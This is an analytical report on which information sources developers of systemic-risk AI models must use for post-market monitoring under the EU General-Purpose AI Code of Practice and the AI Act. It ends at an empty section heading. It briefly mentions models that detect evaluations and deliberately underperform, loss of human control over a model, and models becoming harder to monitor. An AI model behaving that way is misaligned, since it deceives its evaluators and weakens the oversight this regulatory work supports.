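# Information sources for post-market monitoring under the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

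## The Code, the models it covers and what monitoring after release is for

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments for companies that develop large AI models. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025 to help these companies comply with the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. One of its three chapters, Safety and Security, covers only the most capable models. A company that signs this chapter agrees to assess a model's dangers before release, reduce them, and explain its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model developers. The company also agrees to post-market monitoring, which means continuing to watch the model for as long as the company offers it to anyone.

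### Which models the chapter covers

The AI Act distinguishes a model from the products built on it. A chatbot or a recruitment tool is an AI system, and the model is the trained component it runs on. Many systems may use the same model. Under the Act's definition, which the European Commission reproduces in its questions and answers on the Act, a model is general-purpose if it shows "significant generality", competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of downstream systems.

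That leaves much open to interpretation, so the European Commission added an indicative rule in its guidelines. A model counts if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, the usual measure of computing effort) and if it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. According to the Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines, a model above this threshold may still lack generality, and one below it may be general enough to count.

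Models with systemic risk are a narrower category. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale through the chain of businesses that build on the model. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model falls into this category if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times the general-purpose figure. The Commission can also place a model in the category by deciding, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact.

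The computing threshold is an indirect measure of what a model can do, because it is based on how much computation went into training. Presumably for this reason, a developer may contest the presumption by showing that its model's capabilities do not present a systemic risk, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains, and the Commission may amend the threshold as technology changes. Few companies are affected. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the number at "a handful", but said this could change.

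Developers must notify the Commission of these models. Article 55(1) of the Act also requires them to evaluate the models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the models with adequate cybersecurity. A serious incident is an event in which the model's involvement leads to harm such as a death or a major security breach. These duties bind every developer of a systemic-risk model, whether or not it has signed the Code.

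The Code turns these broad duties into working procedures. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, divide the Safety and Security chapter into ten commitments, each with more detailed "measures" beneath it. Every signatory must examine at least four specified systemic risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) harm, where a model makes it much easier to carry out an attack or makes an attack or accident much worse;
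- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model;
- cyber offence, where a model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, for instance by finding software flaws and writing the code to exploit them;
- harmful manipulation, where a model helps someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of powerful decision-makers.

These four systemic risks are a minimum. A signatory must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The drafters' examples include major accidents, damage to public mental health and the concentration of power.

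### Who has signed

On 9 September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. In addition to these, xAI, which develops the Grok models, had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. xAI had called the Code's copyright provisions "clearly over-reach", according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

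At most 22 companies have signed the Safety and Security chapter, which deals with monitoring. The number may be lower, because the chapter is optional for some companies and the Commission does not break its list of 21 down by chapter. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on signing, the chapter is optional for a company that neither has a systemic-risk model in development nor intends to develop one. If such a company signs the chapter anyway, it is expected to name the models to which it will apply the chapter. Even fewer companies will have a systemic-risk model on the market, and the monitoring provisions matter most for them.

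The list of signatories has shrunk. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted 26 companies on the first day, 1 August 2025. Accexible was still on a copy of the European Commission's list from April 2026 but is no longer listed. Signatories may withdraw at any time, but the current page gives no reason for the missing names. The best-known developers, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic, are still listed; *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) named all four as early signatories.

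Meta is the most prominent developer that has not signed the Code. It announced its refusal on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code was published (UGGC Avocats, *AI Act*, 2025). The EU code that Meta was reported to have joined in July 2026 is a different one, on labelling AI-generated content (Bug, *I Meta prihvaća nova europska pravila za označavanje AI generiranih slika*). The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the list of signatories either.

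A company that has a systemic-risk model but does not sign the Code must still show by other means that it meets Article 55. The European Commission suggests a gap analysis that compares the company's own practices with the Code's measures, so even a developer that has rejected the monitoring provisions is likely to be compared against them. For companies that do sign, the drafters state at the outset that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

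### What counts as post-market monitoring

The term "post-market monitoring" comes from product regulation. The AI Act has separate provisions on it for high-risk AI systems, while the Code applies it to models. Samwald and colleagues define it in their glossary as the monitoring of a model from its placing on the market until its retirement, that is, from when the developer first offers it on the EU market until the developer withdraws it.

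Before release, a company may already be using the model internally to write code or to help build its successor, but what it learns then does not count as post-market monitoring. Other parts of the chapter partly cover this earlier use. Signatories must run lighter evaluations at set points throughout a model's life, and their commitment to track serious incidents also covers the whole lifecycle. The end of the monitoring period is harder to determine for an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run. A developer can remove the download page, but existing copies will still work. The glossary does not address whether such a model has been retired, although the copies could still cause the harms that monitoring is meant to detect.

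In the chapter, a "model" is usually a family of versions. It includes the most advanced versions, the corresponding versions with few or no safeguards, and versions in wide use. Monitoring only the flagship chatbot would therefore miss other versions the term covers, such as one fine-tuned for another purpose and used by many businesses.

Monitoring must also address particular risks, because it is part of the commitment on risk analysis, and signatories carry out that analysis for each systemic risk they have identified. A general dashboard of complaints and usage figures might not meet the commitment if it contained no information about a risk such as biological weapons. For each risk, the developer looks for information on the model's capabilities (what it can do), its propensities (what it tends to do), its affordances (what its tools, computing power and surroundings allow it to do)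 and its effects on the world.

### Where the findings go

Suppose a developer tests a new model's ability to break into computer networks. The testers give it a standard set of tools and a few hours of computing time, and the model fails at the harder tasks. Six months after release, a business connects the model to its own network-scanning software and lets it work for several days at a time. The combination succeeds at tasks that the model failed in the laboratory. The original test may have been sound for the set-up it used, but nobody had tested the set-up that the business later built.

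A test can also mislead because of the model's own behaviour. The glossary entry on deception covers models that detect an evaluation and deliberately under-perform. Real-world use may reveal abilities that such a model did not show in testing.

What should the developer do with a discovery like the one about network intrusion? The chapter gives it four uses.

The most urgent question is whether the risk is still acceptable. Under Measure 4.1, a signatory sets tiers for each of the four specified risks. Tiers are measurable levels defined by what a model can do, and at least one must be above the model's present level. The signatory then judges whether the risk is acceptable, using a safety margin that has to allow for capabilities that improve after the assessment, tests that failed to draw out the model's full ability, and safeguards that people get round. The margin is in effect an estimate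 of how wrong the pre-release assessment might be, and monitoring provides evidence on whether that estimate was large enough. If the network intrusions put the model in a higher tier, the developer may find the risk unacceptable. It must then take appropriate measures before proceeding, which can mean restricting access or withdrawing the model, adding safeguards and repeating the assessment.

The discovery also bears on the Model Report, in which a signatory explains to the AI Office why a model's systemic risks are acceptable. The report must list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would fail, so the signatory starts monitoring with its own set of warning signs. Measure 7.6 requires the signatory to update the report when there are reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the explanation. The drafters' examples closely fit the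 network case: access to additional tools, more computing power while the model runs, and material changes in how people use the model or build it into systems. The examples also include serious incidents and near misses, in which a serious incident could have happened but did not.

The deadline for updating a report depends on what prompted the update. If the developer changes the model in a way that calls for a new report, it must complete the assessment and the report before it releases the change. If it learns from monitoring that customers have changed what the model can do, it should finish within "a reasonable amount of time". The second case is arguably more pressing, because the altered use is already under way. With some exceptions, signatories must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, which is a long interval for a fast-moving cyber risk.

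Monitoring information also has a less immediate use in forecasting. Each signatory keeps a Safety and Security Framework, a standing document on how it manages systemic risk. Under Measure 1.1, the signatory must estimate in this document when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution. If customers can push today's model close to the next tier with better tools, the company should probably expect the next model to cross that tier sooner than laboratory scores alone would suggest. The duty to gather monitoring information for these estimates is weaker, however, because signatories promise only their "best efforts".

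Finally, the findings help identify risks in the next assessment. When a signatory lists possible systemic risks under Measure 2.1, it must take into account what monitoring has shown about the model and similar models. The assessment can then include dangers that nobody thought to test for. The intrusion case would sharpen the assessment of cyber offence, which is already on the list. If monitoring revealed unexpected emotional dependence among users, the signatory might add a risk to public mental health that the first assessment had left out.

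All four uses depend on the developer finding out what happens after release, and the Code is less definite about how to do that. Measure 3.5 lists eleven monitoring methods as examples that signatories must take into account, and Measure 9.1 adds further places to look for serious incidents. The AI Office's first formal information requests, in late August 2026, covered the monitoring of models on the market, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents and about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. This report covers which sources of information a signatory must use and how much each can show.

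## Which sources the Code requires and which it only lists

Measure 3.5 of the Code lists eleven methods only as examples, but it also contains firm duties. How free a company is to ignore a source depends on the verb the Code uses for it and on why the company needs the information.

### The firm duties in Measure 3.5

The chapter uses "will" for what signatories commit to do. They "will conduct appropriate post-market monitoring" to assess present risks, but they promise only best efforts for forecasts of higher risk tiers. A company can therefore keep the forecasting commitment even if its efforts produce little useful information, but it breaks the monitoring commitment if it fails to look for evidence that its present model has become dangerous.

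Monitoring must gather information about the model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects". The word "appropriate" mostly prevents a company from taking "and/or" literally and covering only one of the four. The glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. A list of the tools that customers connect to the model, for example, covers affordances but will rarely show whether a risk such as mass manipulation has grown.

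A signatory that provides or deploys AI systems containing its own model must also monitor the model inside those systems. The duty has no other condition. Under the AI Act, deploying a system means using it under one's own authority, so the duty probably also covers a company whose staff use a coding assistant built on its released model. The measure uses the verb "include", and under the glossary "including" introduces a minimum. Monitoring its own products is therefore the least a company must do, and it may not be enough if most of the risk arises in products that other businesses have built.

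The remaining firm duty is to give independent external evaluators, meaning testers free from the signatory's control, access to the model. The signatory must give an adequate number of them free access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. This duty does not apply to a given risk if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, usually one that has already been through the full assessment. The rest of the monitoring duty still applies.

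ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), a civil-society commentary, criticises the same exemption where the chapter applies it to outside evaluations in the full risk assessment. ALLAI argues that even models with similar architectures can pose different risks depending on who uses them, how and where. The objection seems stronger for monitoring, because use changes after release. The test for similarity relies largely on benchmark scores, known characteristics of the model and the risk scenarios a company can foresee. A model also fails the test if there are other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has materially increased, but a company will find such grounds only if its other monitoring works.

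### Every source and its status

The table below gives each source's status under Measure 3.5 and the other provisions that mention it. "Example" means that the signatory must take the method into account when designing its monitoring and must consider it again under Measure 9.1 for tracking serious incidents, but neither provision expressly requires the signatory to adopt it. Measure 3.1 covers "model-independent information", which is research and data that no single model produced but that helps in assessing several. Appendix 4.5 covers security against theft and unauthorised access.

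| Source | Status in Measure 3.5 | Status elsewhere in the chapter |
|---|---|---|
| The model inside the signatory's own AI systems | Required if the signatory has such systems | – |
| Access for independent external evaluators | Required unless the model is similarly safe or safer | Outside evaluation is also part of the full risk assessment, with exceptions |
| End-user feedback | Example | 9.1: signatories must make it easier for users to report serious incidents |
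| Reporting channels, possibly anonymous | Example | 9.1: signatories must tell third parties about direct channels, "if available"; 4.5: a secure channel for security problems, or an alternative |
| Incident reporting forms | Example | 9.1: a possible way to make reporting easier |
| Bug bounties (rewards for finding flaws) | Example | 4.5: bounties for testing public-facing endpoints, as appropriate, or an alternative |
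| Community-driven evaluations and public leaderboards | Example | – |
| Frequent dialogue with affected stakeholders | Example | 3.1: interviews, surveys and consultations are examples |
| Software repositories, known malware, public forums and social media | Example | 9.1: signatories must review outside sources, such as social media posts |
| Support for scientific study of the model | Example | 9.1: research papers are one of the outside sources named |
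| Privacy-preserving logging and metadata analysis | Example | 9.2: incident reports must cover relevant inputs and outputs, as far as the signatory knows them |
| Information on breaches of use restrictions and resulting incidents | Example | 9.2: incident reports must cover circumvented safeguards, as far as the signatory knows of them |
| Aspects of the model that outsiders cannot see, such as hidden chains of thought (the model's written reasoning) | Example | – |
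| Police and media reports | Not listed | 9.1: named among the outside sources |
| Incident databases | Not listed | 9.1: named among the outside sources; 3.1: example |
| Market analyses, literature reviews, training-data reviews, trend forecasts and expert panels | Not listed | 3.1: examples |

### How the purpose changes the duty

The status of some sources depends on why a company uses them, and social media is the clearest example. Reading a forum to learn how people use the model is one of the examples in Measure 3.5. Reading the same forum to find deaths or break-ins in which the model may have played a part is part of a duty, because under Measure 9.1 signatories "will" review other sources of information. Measure 9.1 lists particular sources after the words "such as", so a company could probably leave out police reports if it had no practical way to obtain them, but it could not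 leave out every outside source.

In practice, this probably makes it hard for a company to avoid monitoring social media altogether. A company whose staff and software already search public posts for serious incidents can also look for new patterns of use at little extra cost. It would need a good reason to tell its analysts to disregard the near misses and unexpected uses they find. Still, Measure 9.1 does not specify how often the company must search, in which languages or with how much effort. Commitment 9 requires only that the processes be "appropriate".

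It is less clear whether the Code requires reporting channels. Under Measure 9.1, signatories will "facilitate" reports of serious incidents from users, businesses that build on or modify the model, and other third parties by informing them of direct reporting channels, "if available". Read literally, a company without a channel has nothing to inform them of, and Measure 3.5 lists setting up a channel only as an example. Measure 9.1 also allows reports to go to the AI Office or national authorities, so the company could direct people there if an official channel exists. A company that created no channel and told nobody about any official ones might comply with the wording, but it would be hard to call that an appropriate process for keeping track of incidents.

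The same problem arises with records of the model's inputs and outputs. A serious incident report must eventually include a root cause analysis, covering the outputs that led to the incident and the inputs that produced them. Signatories provide this information "to the best of their knowledge" and may record that they do not yet have some of it. It is unclear whether a company that never kept any logs complies just by reporting that it does not know.

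One of the chapter's recitals, the introductory statements that explain its aims, supports the opposite answer. Samwald and colleagues write there that signatories need to track relevant information before an incident, because it is often scattered and may be overwritten by the time the company hears of the event. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by the law firm act legal, likewise treats tracking as part of a set of obligations that go "well beyond ad-hoc reporting". None of this makes full logging compulsory, but a company that deliberately keeps no records will find it difficult to use its lack of information as a defence.

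The Code is stricter about bug bounties for security than for monitoring. Measure 6.2 requires a signatory either to implement the security measures in Appendix 4, which include competitive bounties for testing public-facing endpoints, or to adopt an alternative that achieves the same objective and justify it in its Model Report. These bounties reward people for finding software weaknesses that might let an intruder reach the model. They do not necessarily reward someone who gets the model to explain how to make a nerve agent, though such findings matter more for monitoring. A company could therefore run a good security bounty and still have no bounty on the model's behaviour.

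Signatories also gather different kinds of information at different times. Under Measure 3.1, they "will gather" model-independent information, with a breadth and depth appropriate to the risk, "using methods such as" the eight it lists. This is part of the full risk assessment, which a company carries out before release and again when it has grounds to update the Model Report. Measure 1.2, which sets out what signatories do continuously, mentions post-market monitoring and information about serious incidents, but not model-independent information. A company might therefore consult an incident database for industry-wide trends only when it prepares an assessment, whereas searching for incidents involving its own model continues throughout the model's life.

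### Three readings of the list

There is little published commentary on how much freedom a signatory has over the eleven methods. ALLAI, for example, mentions post-market monitoring only as one of several elements of risk analysis. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) studies Commitment 8 and does not answer the question, but its method can be applied here. The study starts from the ordinary meaning of the words, then considers the surrounding text and related law, and then the purpose of the provision. It also applies two general principles of EU law, proportionality and *effet utile*. Under *effet utile*, an interpreter prefers a reading that gives a provision practical effect.

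#### A free menu

The most permissive reading treats the list as a set of suggestions. The argument runs as follows:

1. The chapter calls the methods "examples" and joins them with "and/or". The drafters had a defined word for a minimum set, "including", and did not use it for this list.
2. People can take an option into account and then decide against it.
3. Where the drafters meant a company to follow a list or justify an alternative, they wrote that down, as they did for security measures.
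4. A signatory may therefore use any of the methods or none, and need not explain its choice.

The first three premises are sound and show that the list does not make any single method compulsory for everyone, but the conclusion is stronger than they support. A company that used none of the eleven methods, and nothing equivalent, would have very little information about its model in the outside world, so its monitoring would not be "suitable and necessary" for judging whether the risk was still acceptable. The recital on interpretation also counts against this reading, since it calls for purposive interpretation focused on assessing and mitigating systemic risk.

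Premise 2 is true of a company that has considered the listed methods, but the conclusion would also cover a company that never read the list. If that were right, the duty to take the methods into account would have no effect, which the principle of *effet utile* is meant to avoid.

A company owes an explanation under Measure 10.1, which requires Signatories to keep track of the "processes, measures, and key decisions" in their risk assessment so that they can show the AI Office on request how they adhered to the chapter. Measure 7.1 also requires the Model Report to describe how the model "has been used and is expected to be used". A company needs some source for that description once the model is on the market, though the measure does not name one.

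#### A duty to consider and justify

A stricter reading relies on the word "will" in "will take into account". The same phrase appears elsewhere in the chapter, where a company's safety margin "will take into account" the possibility that its tests failed to draw out the model's full ability. A company that left this possibility out of its calculations would not have taken it into account. On this reading, each of the eleven methods must likewise play a part in the company's reasoning about its monitoring, even if the company then rejects it.

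On this reading, the AI Office must also be able to check this reasoning, because one of the Code's stated objectives is to enable the office to assess compliance, and Measure 10.1 provides for the necessary records. A signatory would therefore have to record a reason for every listed method it leaves out.

Measure 10.1 requires a signatory to justify choosing a particular best practice, state-of-the-art method or more innovative method that it relies on. It contains no similar requirement for rejected methods, though the security provisions show that the drafters could have added one. A company may also compile its records when the AI Office asks for them, so it need not maintain a table with eleven written reasons.

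The argument does hold for some omissions, such as keeping no logs of a popular chatbot, which are plainly "key decisions" because they leave a large gap in what the company knows. Declining to run a public leaderboard is usually not a key decision, though the company should still be able to say that it considered the idea. The recital on purposive interpretation supports this distinction, since a record is most useful where the missing information is relevant to whether the risk is acceptable.

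This reading is limited to reasons and records, and a company could fully document a bad decision. Under the definition of "appropriate", the monitoring itself must also be good enough for the risk. Similarly, Measure 7.1 calls for an account of how people have used the model, and an explanation of why the company doesn't know would be a poor substitute.

#### A practical minimum

The most demanding reading holds that some listed methods are compulsory in effect, whatever the word "examples" suggests:

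1. Monitoring must be "suitable and necessary" for its purpose. According to the recital on lifecycle management, appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced process can conclusively rule out the risk.
2. Other measures call for facts about real use. Model Reports must describe it, and incident reports must trace the inputs and outputs that led to harm and any connected patterns that monitoring has detected.
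3. A company that runs the model on its own servers obtains these facts mainly from logs and from what users report.
4. The glossary defines best practice by what developers of systemic-risk models accept as working best. If they all use logs and user reports, a company that uses neither has fallen behind.
5. Signatories must therefore adopt at least a core of the list.

Measure 7.1 supports this argument less than premise 2 implies. It calls for a description of use but doesn't set the level of detail, so a company might write an acceptable one from sales records, customer interviews and surveys. The company completes the first Model Report around the time of release, when there may have been little use outside the company to describe. The measure becomes more demanding when the company updates the report after the model has been on the market for months. Incident reports support the argument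 better, because a company cannot reconstruct the conversation that preceded an attack from sales records.

Premise 4 has a different weakness. Under the glossary, a measure may be appropriate if it follows best practice, the state of the art or a more innovative approach. Under another recital, more efficient alternatives are welcome if they achieve equal or better safety. A company may therefore depart from its competitors' practices if it can show that its own method works at least as well.

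*Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial web edition of the text, reproduces a statement by the chairs and vice-chairs that they drafted the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies. If so few developers define best practice, they can lower it by all neglecting the same source. ALLAI criticises the Code more generally for relying on existing industry practice. The requirement to adopt the state of the art, which the glossary places beyond best practice, is a partial safeguard.

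The AI Office appears to regard usage data as valuable. At a meeting with signatories on 17 July 2026, it gave a presentation on how analysing the use of released models can support monitoring and risk assessment, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). The presentation did not create a requirement for every signatory to log its traffic.

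This reading is persuasive in a weaker form, in which a company must use a listed method for a particular risk when nothing else would supply the information the assessment needs. The obligation then comes from the word "appropriate" and the company's circumstances. The strong form, in which every company must use all eleven methods, fails because it would turn "examples" into "requirements" and disregard proportionality.

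#### The reading that fits best

The modest version of the duty to consider, combined with the weaker form of the practical minimum, fits the text best. On this reading, a signatory must consider all eleven methods, be able to explain significant omissions, and adopt any method for which it has no adequate substitute. Even a company that used all eleven could fall short if it used them superficially. Measure 8.1, on internal responsibilities, presumes that a company complies if it follows a specified arrangement, but Measure 3.5 contains no such presumption.

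The AI Office could settle some of this by issuing guidance. According to the European Commission, the office may clarify concepts in the Code this way, and signatories recognise that they must interpret the chapter in line with that guidance. The chairs and vice-chairs urged the office to provide ongoing guidance on compliance as circumstances change.

### Three imagined signatories

The effect of this reading depends on how a company releases its model. The three imaginary companies below each want to save money by dropping user feedback, bug bounties or logging. "Lawfully" here means in keeping with the Code.

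#### A company with a popular chatbot

The first company offers its model only through a chatbot with millions of users. The chatbot is an AI system containing the company's own model, so the company must monitor the model there.

A company could remove its thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. These mostly record whether people liked an answer, and other methods may produce better evidence about systemic risk. Dropping user feedback altogether would be much harder to justify. If the company has identified a risk to public mental health, for example, users and their families may know about effects that never appear in a conversation. Under Measure 9.1, the company must in any case make it easier for users to report serious incidents.

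A bounty for harmful model behaviour is the easiest of the three to drop. The company might instead rely on its own testers and independent external evaluators, if together they can find the same weaknesses. To drop a security bounty, however, it would have to adopt an alternative and justify it in the Model Report.

The company probably could not drop logging entirely, because without any record of inputs and outputs it would struggle to monitor the model inside its own product or explain how an incident happened. It can choose its methods, though. Measure 3.5 gives "privacy-preserving" logging and metadata analysis as an example, so the company need not store every conversation indefinitely or have employees read them.

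#### A company that sells only API access

The second company sells access to its model through an application programming interface (API), which lets other businesses' software send requests to the model. It has no consumer product. The duty to monitor its own AI systems may not apply, but it could if the company runs an assistant for its own staff or a test page where visitors can try the model.

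This company has the strongest case for dropping direct feedback from end users, because they deal with its business customers and may not know which model they are using. Reports from those customers are a reasonable substitute for monitoring purposes. The company must still facilitate reports of serious incidents from both users and businesses, for instance by asking its customers to pass on the details of a reporting channel.

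The position on bounties is much the same as for the chatbot company. Outside researchers can test the model through the API, and a bounty might encourage them, but evaluators and internal testing could substitute for a bounty. The company's public-facing endpoints also need security testing under Appendix 4.5.

A company whose largest customers insist by contract that it store no prompts or answers might still be able to screen requests as they pass through its servers and keep metadata, such as the volume and timing of unusual activity. That could be enough for some risks. For cyber offence, where an attack may consist of many requests that each look harmless, the company would have to show that it can recognise the pattern without keeping the text. If it cannot, contracts that prevent all logging are difficult to reconcile with appropriate monitoring, because the company chose to sign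 them and a customer's wish for confidentiality does not reduce the risk.

#### A company that releases open weights

The third company publishes its model's parameters for anyone to download and offers no hosted version. It cannot log what happens on other people's computers, so logging is not a "suitable" method for downloaded copies and the company may leave it out. If the company later offers a hosted chatbot on the same model, the reasoning for the chatbot company applies to that service.

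A provider that has no logs depends more on the other sources. Public forums, software repositories and known malware may show how people have modified the model or removed its safeguards. Independent research and community-driven evaluations can reveal what the modified versions can do. Neglecting these sources would be a more serious omission for such a provider than for one with detailed records, and dropping user feedback would be hard to defend for the same reason. A public page for reporting problems costs little, and the people who adapt the model may notice a new capability before anyone else.

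The Code still lists a bounty on the model's behaviour only as an example, and the company could do without one if other outside testing were strong. The stricter rule on security bounties no longer applies to this model, because the security commitment ends when a company makes the parameters publicly available.

Publishing the parameters also counts as giving independent external evaluators access. This may not be enough if the company has withheld a version with fewer safeguards, since evaluators are entitled to that version too unless the exemption applies. The AI Office may offer small companies support or resources to help them comply with Measure 3.5.

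## How far a voluntary code binds a developer

The Commission can fine a company for breaking the AI Act, but not simply for breaking the Code. Poor monitoring may breach Article 55 of the Act, which applies whether or not the company has signed the Code. Signatories can use the Code to show that they meet Article 55, and since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand proof.

### The duty in the Act itself

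Two of the four obligations in Article 55(1) are very hard to meet without post-market monitoring, although the provision does not use that term. Point (b) requires a developer to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from the model's development, its placing on the market or its use. The developer cannot assess the risks of use without knowing something about how people use the model. Point (c) requires it to track and document serious incidents and report them without undue delay, so it needs a way to learn of them.

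Post-market monitoring appears in recital 114 of the Act as one example of how a developer might continuously assess and mitigate systemic risk. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told journalists in Lisbon in November 2026 that monitoring a model once it is on the market is an obligation under the AI Act. That is a natural reading of Article 55, though only the EU courts can settle the question. Even on her reading, the Act does not specify how a company should monitor, and the references to logs, feedback forms and forum searches come from the Code.

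The duty has applied since 2 August 2025. For models already on the market by that date, developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A company could therefore have to monitor its newest model fully while it still has time to set up monitoring for an older one with more users.

### What signing changes

Article 56 provides for codes of practice. Under Article 55(2), a developer of a systemic-risk model may rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body draws up at the Commission's request.

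A developer that signs the Code may offer its adherence as evidence that it meets its obligations, and the AI Office decides how much weight to give that evidence. Commentary on the Code often credits signatories with a "presumption of conformity", but Article 55(2) gives that presumption only to companies that comply with a harmonised standard. The law presumes that such a company meets the obligations the standard covers, and an authority that disagrees must rebut the presumption.

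The Code doesn't specify how often a company must search public forums for serious incidents, only that the process be "appropriate". A company that searches once a month therefore has to explain why that is often enough for a model that can help someone break into computer networks. If a harmonised standard specified monthly searches, the AI Office would instead have to explain why a company that followed it had still fallen short.

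This openness is one reason adherence to the Code cannot be conclusive evidence of compliance, a limit that Samwald and colleagues acknowledge in the chapter's first objective. Two companies can both claim in good faith to follow Measure 3.5 and run monitoring programmes of very different quality. Another reason is the Code's legal rank. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), 13 independent experts developed the Code with input from over 1,000 stakeholders, but the experts had no power to narrow a duty that the EU's legislature had enacted.

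The Commission promised signatories a "reduced administrative burden" and more legal certainty, according to Andrews in *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. The size of that advantage depends on how the AI Office acts. According to an analysis summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103*, handling signatories differently from other developers is one of the early choices that will determine how seriously developers take the EU's approach.

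A company that has not signed the code must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. Agence Europe's *‘General-Purpose AI Code of Practice’ unveiled in extremis by European Commission* describes this as having to prove compliance, which can overstate the contrast, since signatories also have to show that they comply. In practice, a signatory can organise its explanation around measures that the AI Office already knows. Meta, for instance, has not promised to consider the eleven listed methods. It would have to explain from the beginning how it learns about dangerous uses of any systemic-risk model it offers, how it hears of serious incidents, and why those arrangements are adequate.

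| | Signatory | Developer that has not signed |
|---|---|---|
| Duties under Article 55 | Apply in full | Apply in full |
| How it shows that its monitoring is adequate | By reference to the Code's measures | By alternative adequate means, which the Commission assesses |
| The eleven listed methods | Must take them into account | No promise to do so, but the Commission suggests a comparison with the Code |
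| Presumption of conformity | None from signing | None |
| Information requests and fines | Possible; the Commission takes Code commitments into account when it sets a fine | Possible |

### If a signatory ignores a measure

A signatory might run a popular chatbot without monitoring how its model behaves there, although Measure 3.5 requires it to. Breach of a code is not among the grounds for fining model developers in Article 101. But the company can no longer cite the Code as evidence that it meets this part of its duty. On monitoring, it is then in much the same position as a non-signatory and needs another adequate way to learn what happens in the chatbot.

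An outside research group with good access to users might supply the information a company is missing. If the company has no alternative source, the AI Office could conclude that it has failed to assess risks stemming from use, which would breach Article 55 itself and be grounds for a fine.

Signing the code could affect the size of a fine, because Article 101 requires the Commission to take commitments made in codes of practice into account when it sets the amount. The article does not specify whether they should raise or lower it. A company that honoured its commitments but still breached the Act could reasonably ask for leniency. One that ignored them would have a much weaker claim, and the Commission might treat the failure as a sign of negligence.

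Leaving out one of the listed examples is less serious, though the AI Office could ask about that too.

### The powers available since August 2026

For the first year the AI Office relied on technical compliance dialogues, discussions with developers about their practices. The European Commission still describes these as "a first tool of choice", but in March 2026 an official said that larger developers had been hesitant to share information, while some smaller ones had been forthcoming (Bertuzzi, 2026).

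Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to request information, demand access to a model to evaluate it, and require measures to reduce risk. The Commission can also restrict a model's availability, or have it withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The percentage is higher for any company with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

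Requests for information are likely to be the AI Office's main tool for checking a company's monitoring. Under Article 92, the AI Office may also evaluate a model if the information it has gathered is insufficient. An implementing regulation in force since 10 August 2026 covers the technical means of access and the selection of independent experts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Experts with access to a model can find out whether it helps with a cyberattack, but not whether anyone at the company would notice a customer using it for one. To find that out, the AI Office needs the company's records and the people who keep them.

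The AI Office may sometimes be able to inspect premises and interview people. Mondaq describes these powers only in connection with AI systems that the Office supervises, which include systems that a company builds on its own model. A company with its own chatbot could therefore face closer scrutiny than one that only sells access to a model, though the inspection would have to concern the chatbot's compliance.

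The Commission's power to order improvements is also narrower than the summaries suggest. As adopted in 2024, Article 93 allows it to require measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, copyright policy and representatives in the EU. The Commission can also require mitigation measures if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. Inadequate monitoring may not meet that condition if the model performs safely in the evaluation. The Commission could still fine the company for breaching Article 55, or restrict the model in a serious case.

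Before ordering any measures under Article 93, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue in which the company can offer commitments to mitigate a systemic risk. The Commission can then make those commitments binding by decision. If they included better monitoring, that voluntary promise could become an obligation specific to that company.

### The first information requests

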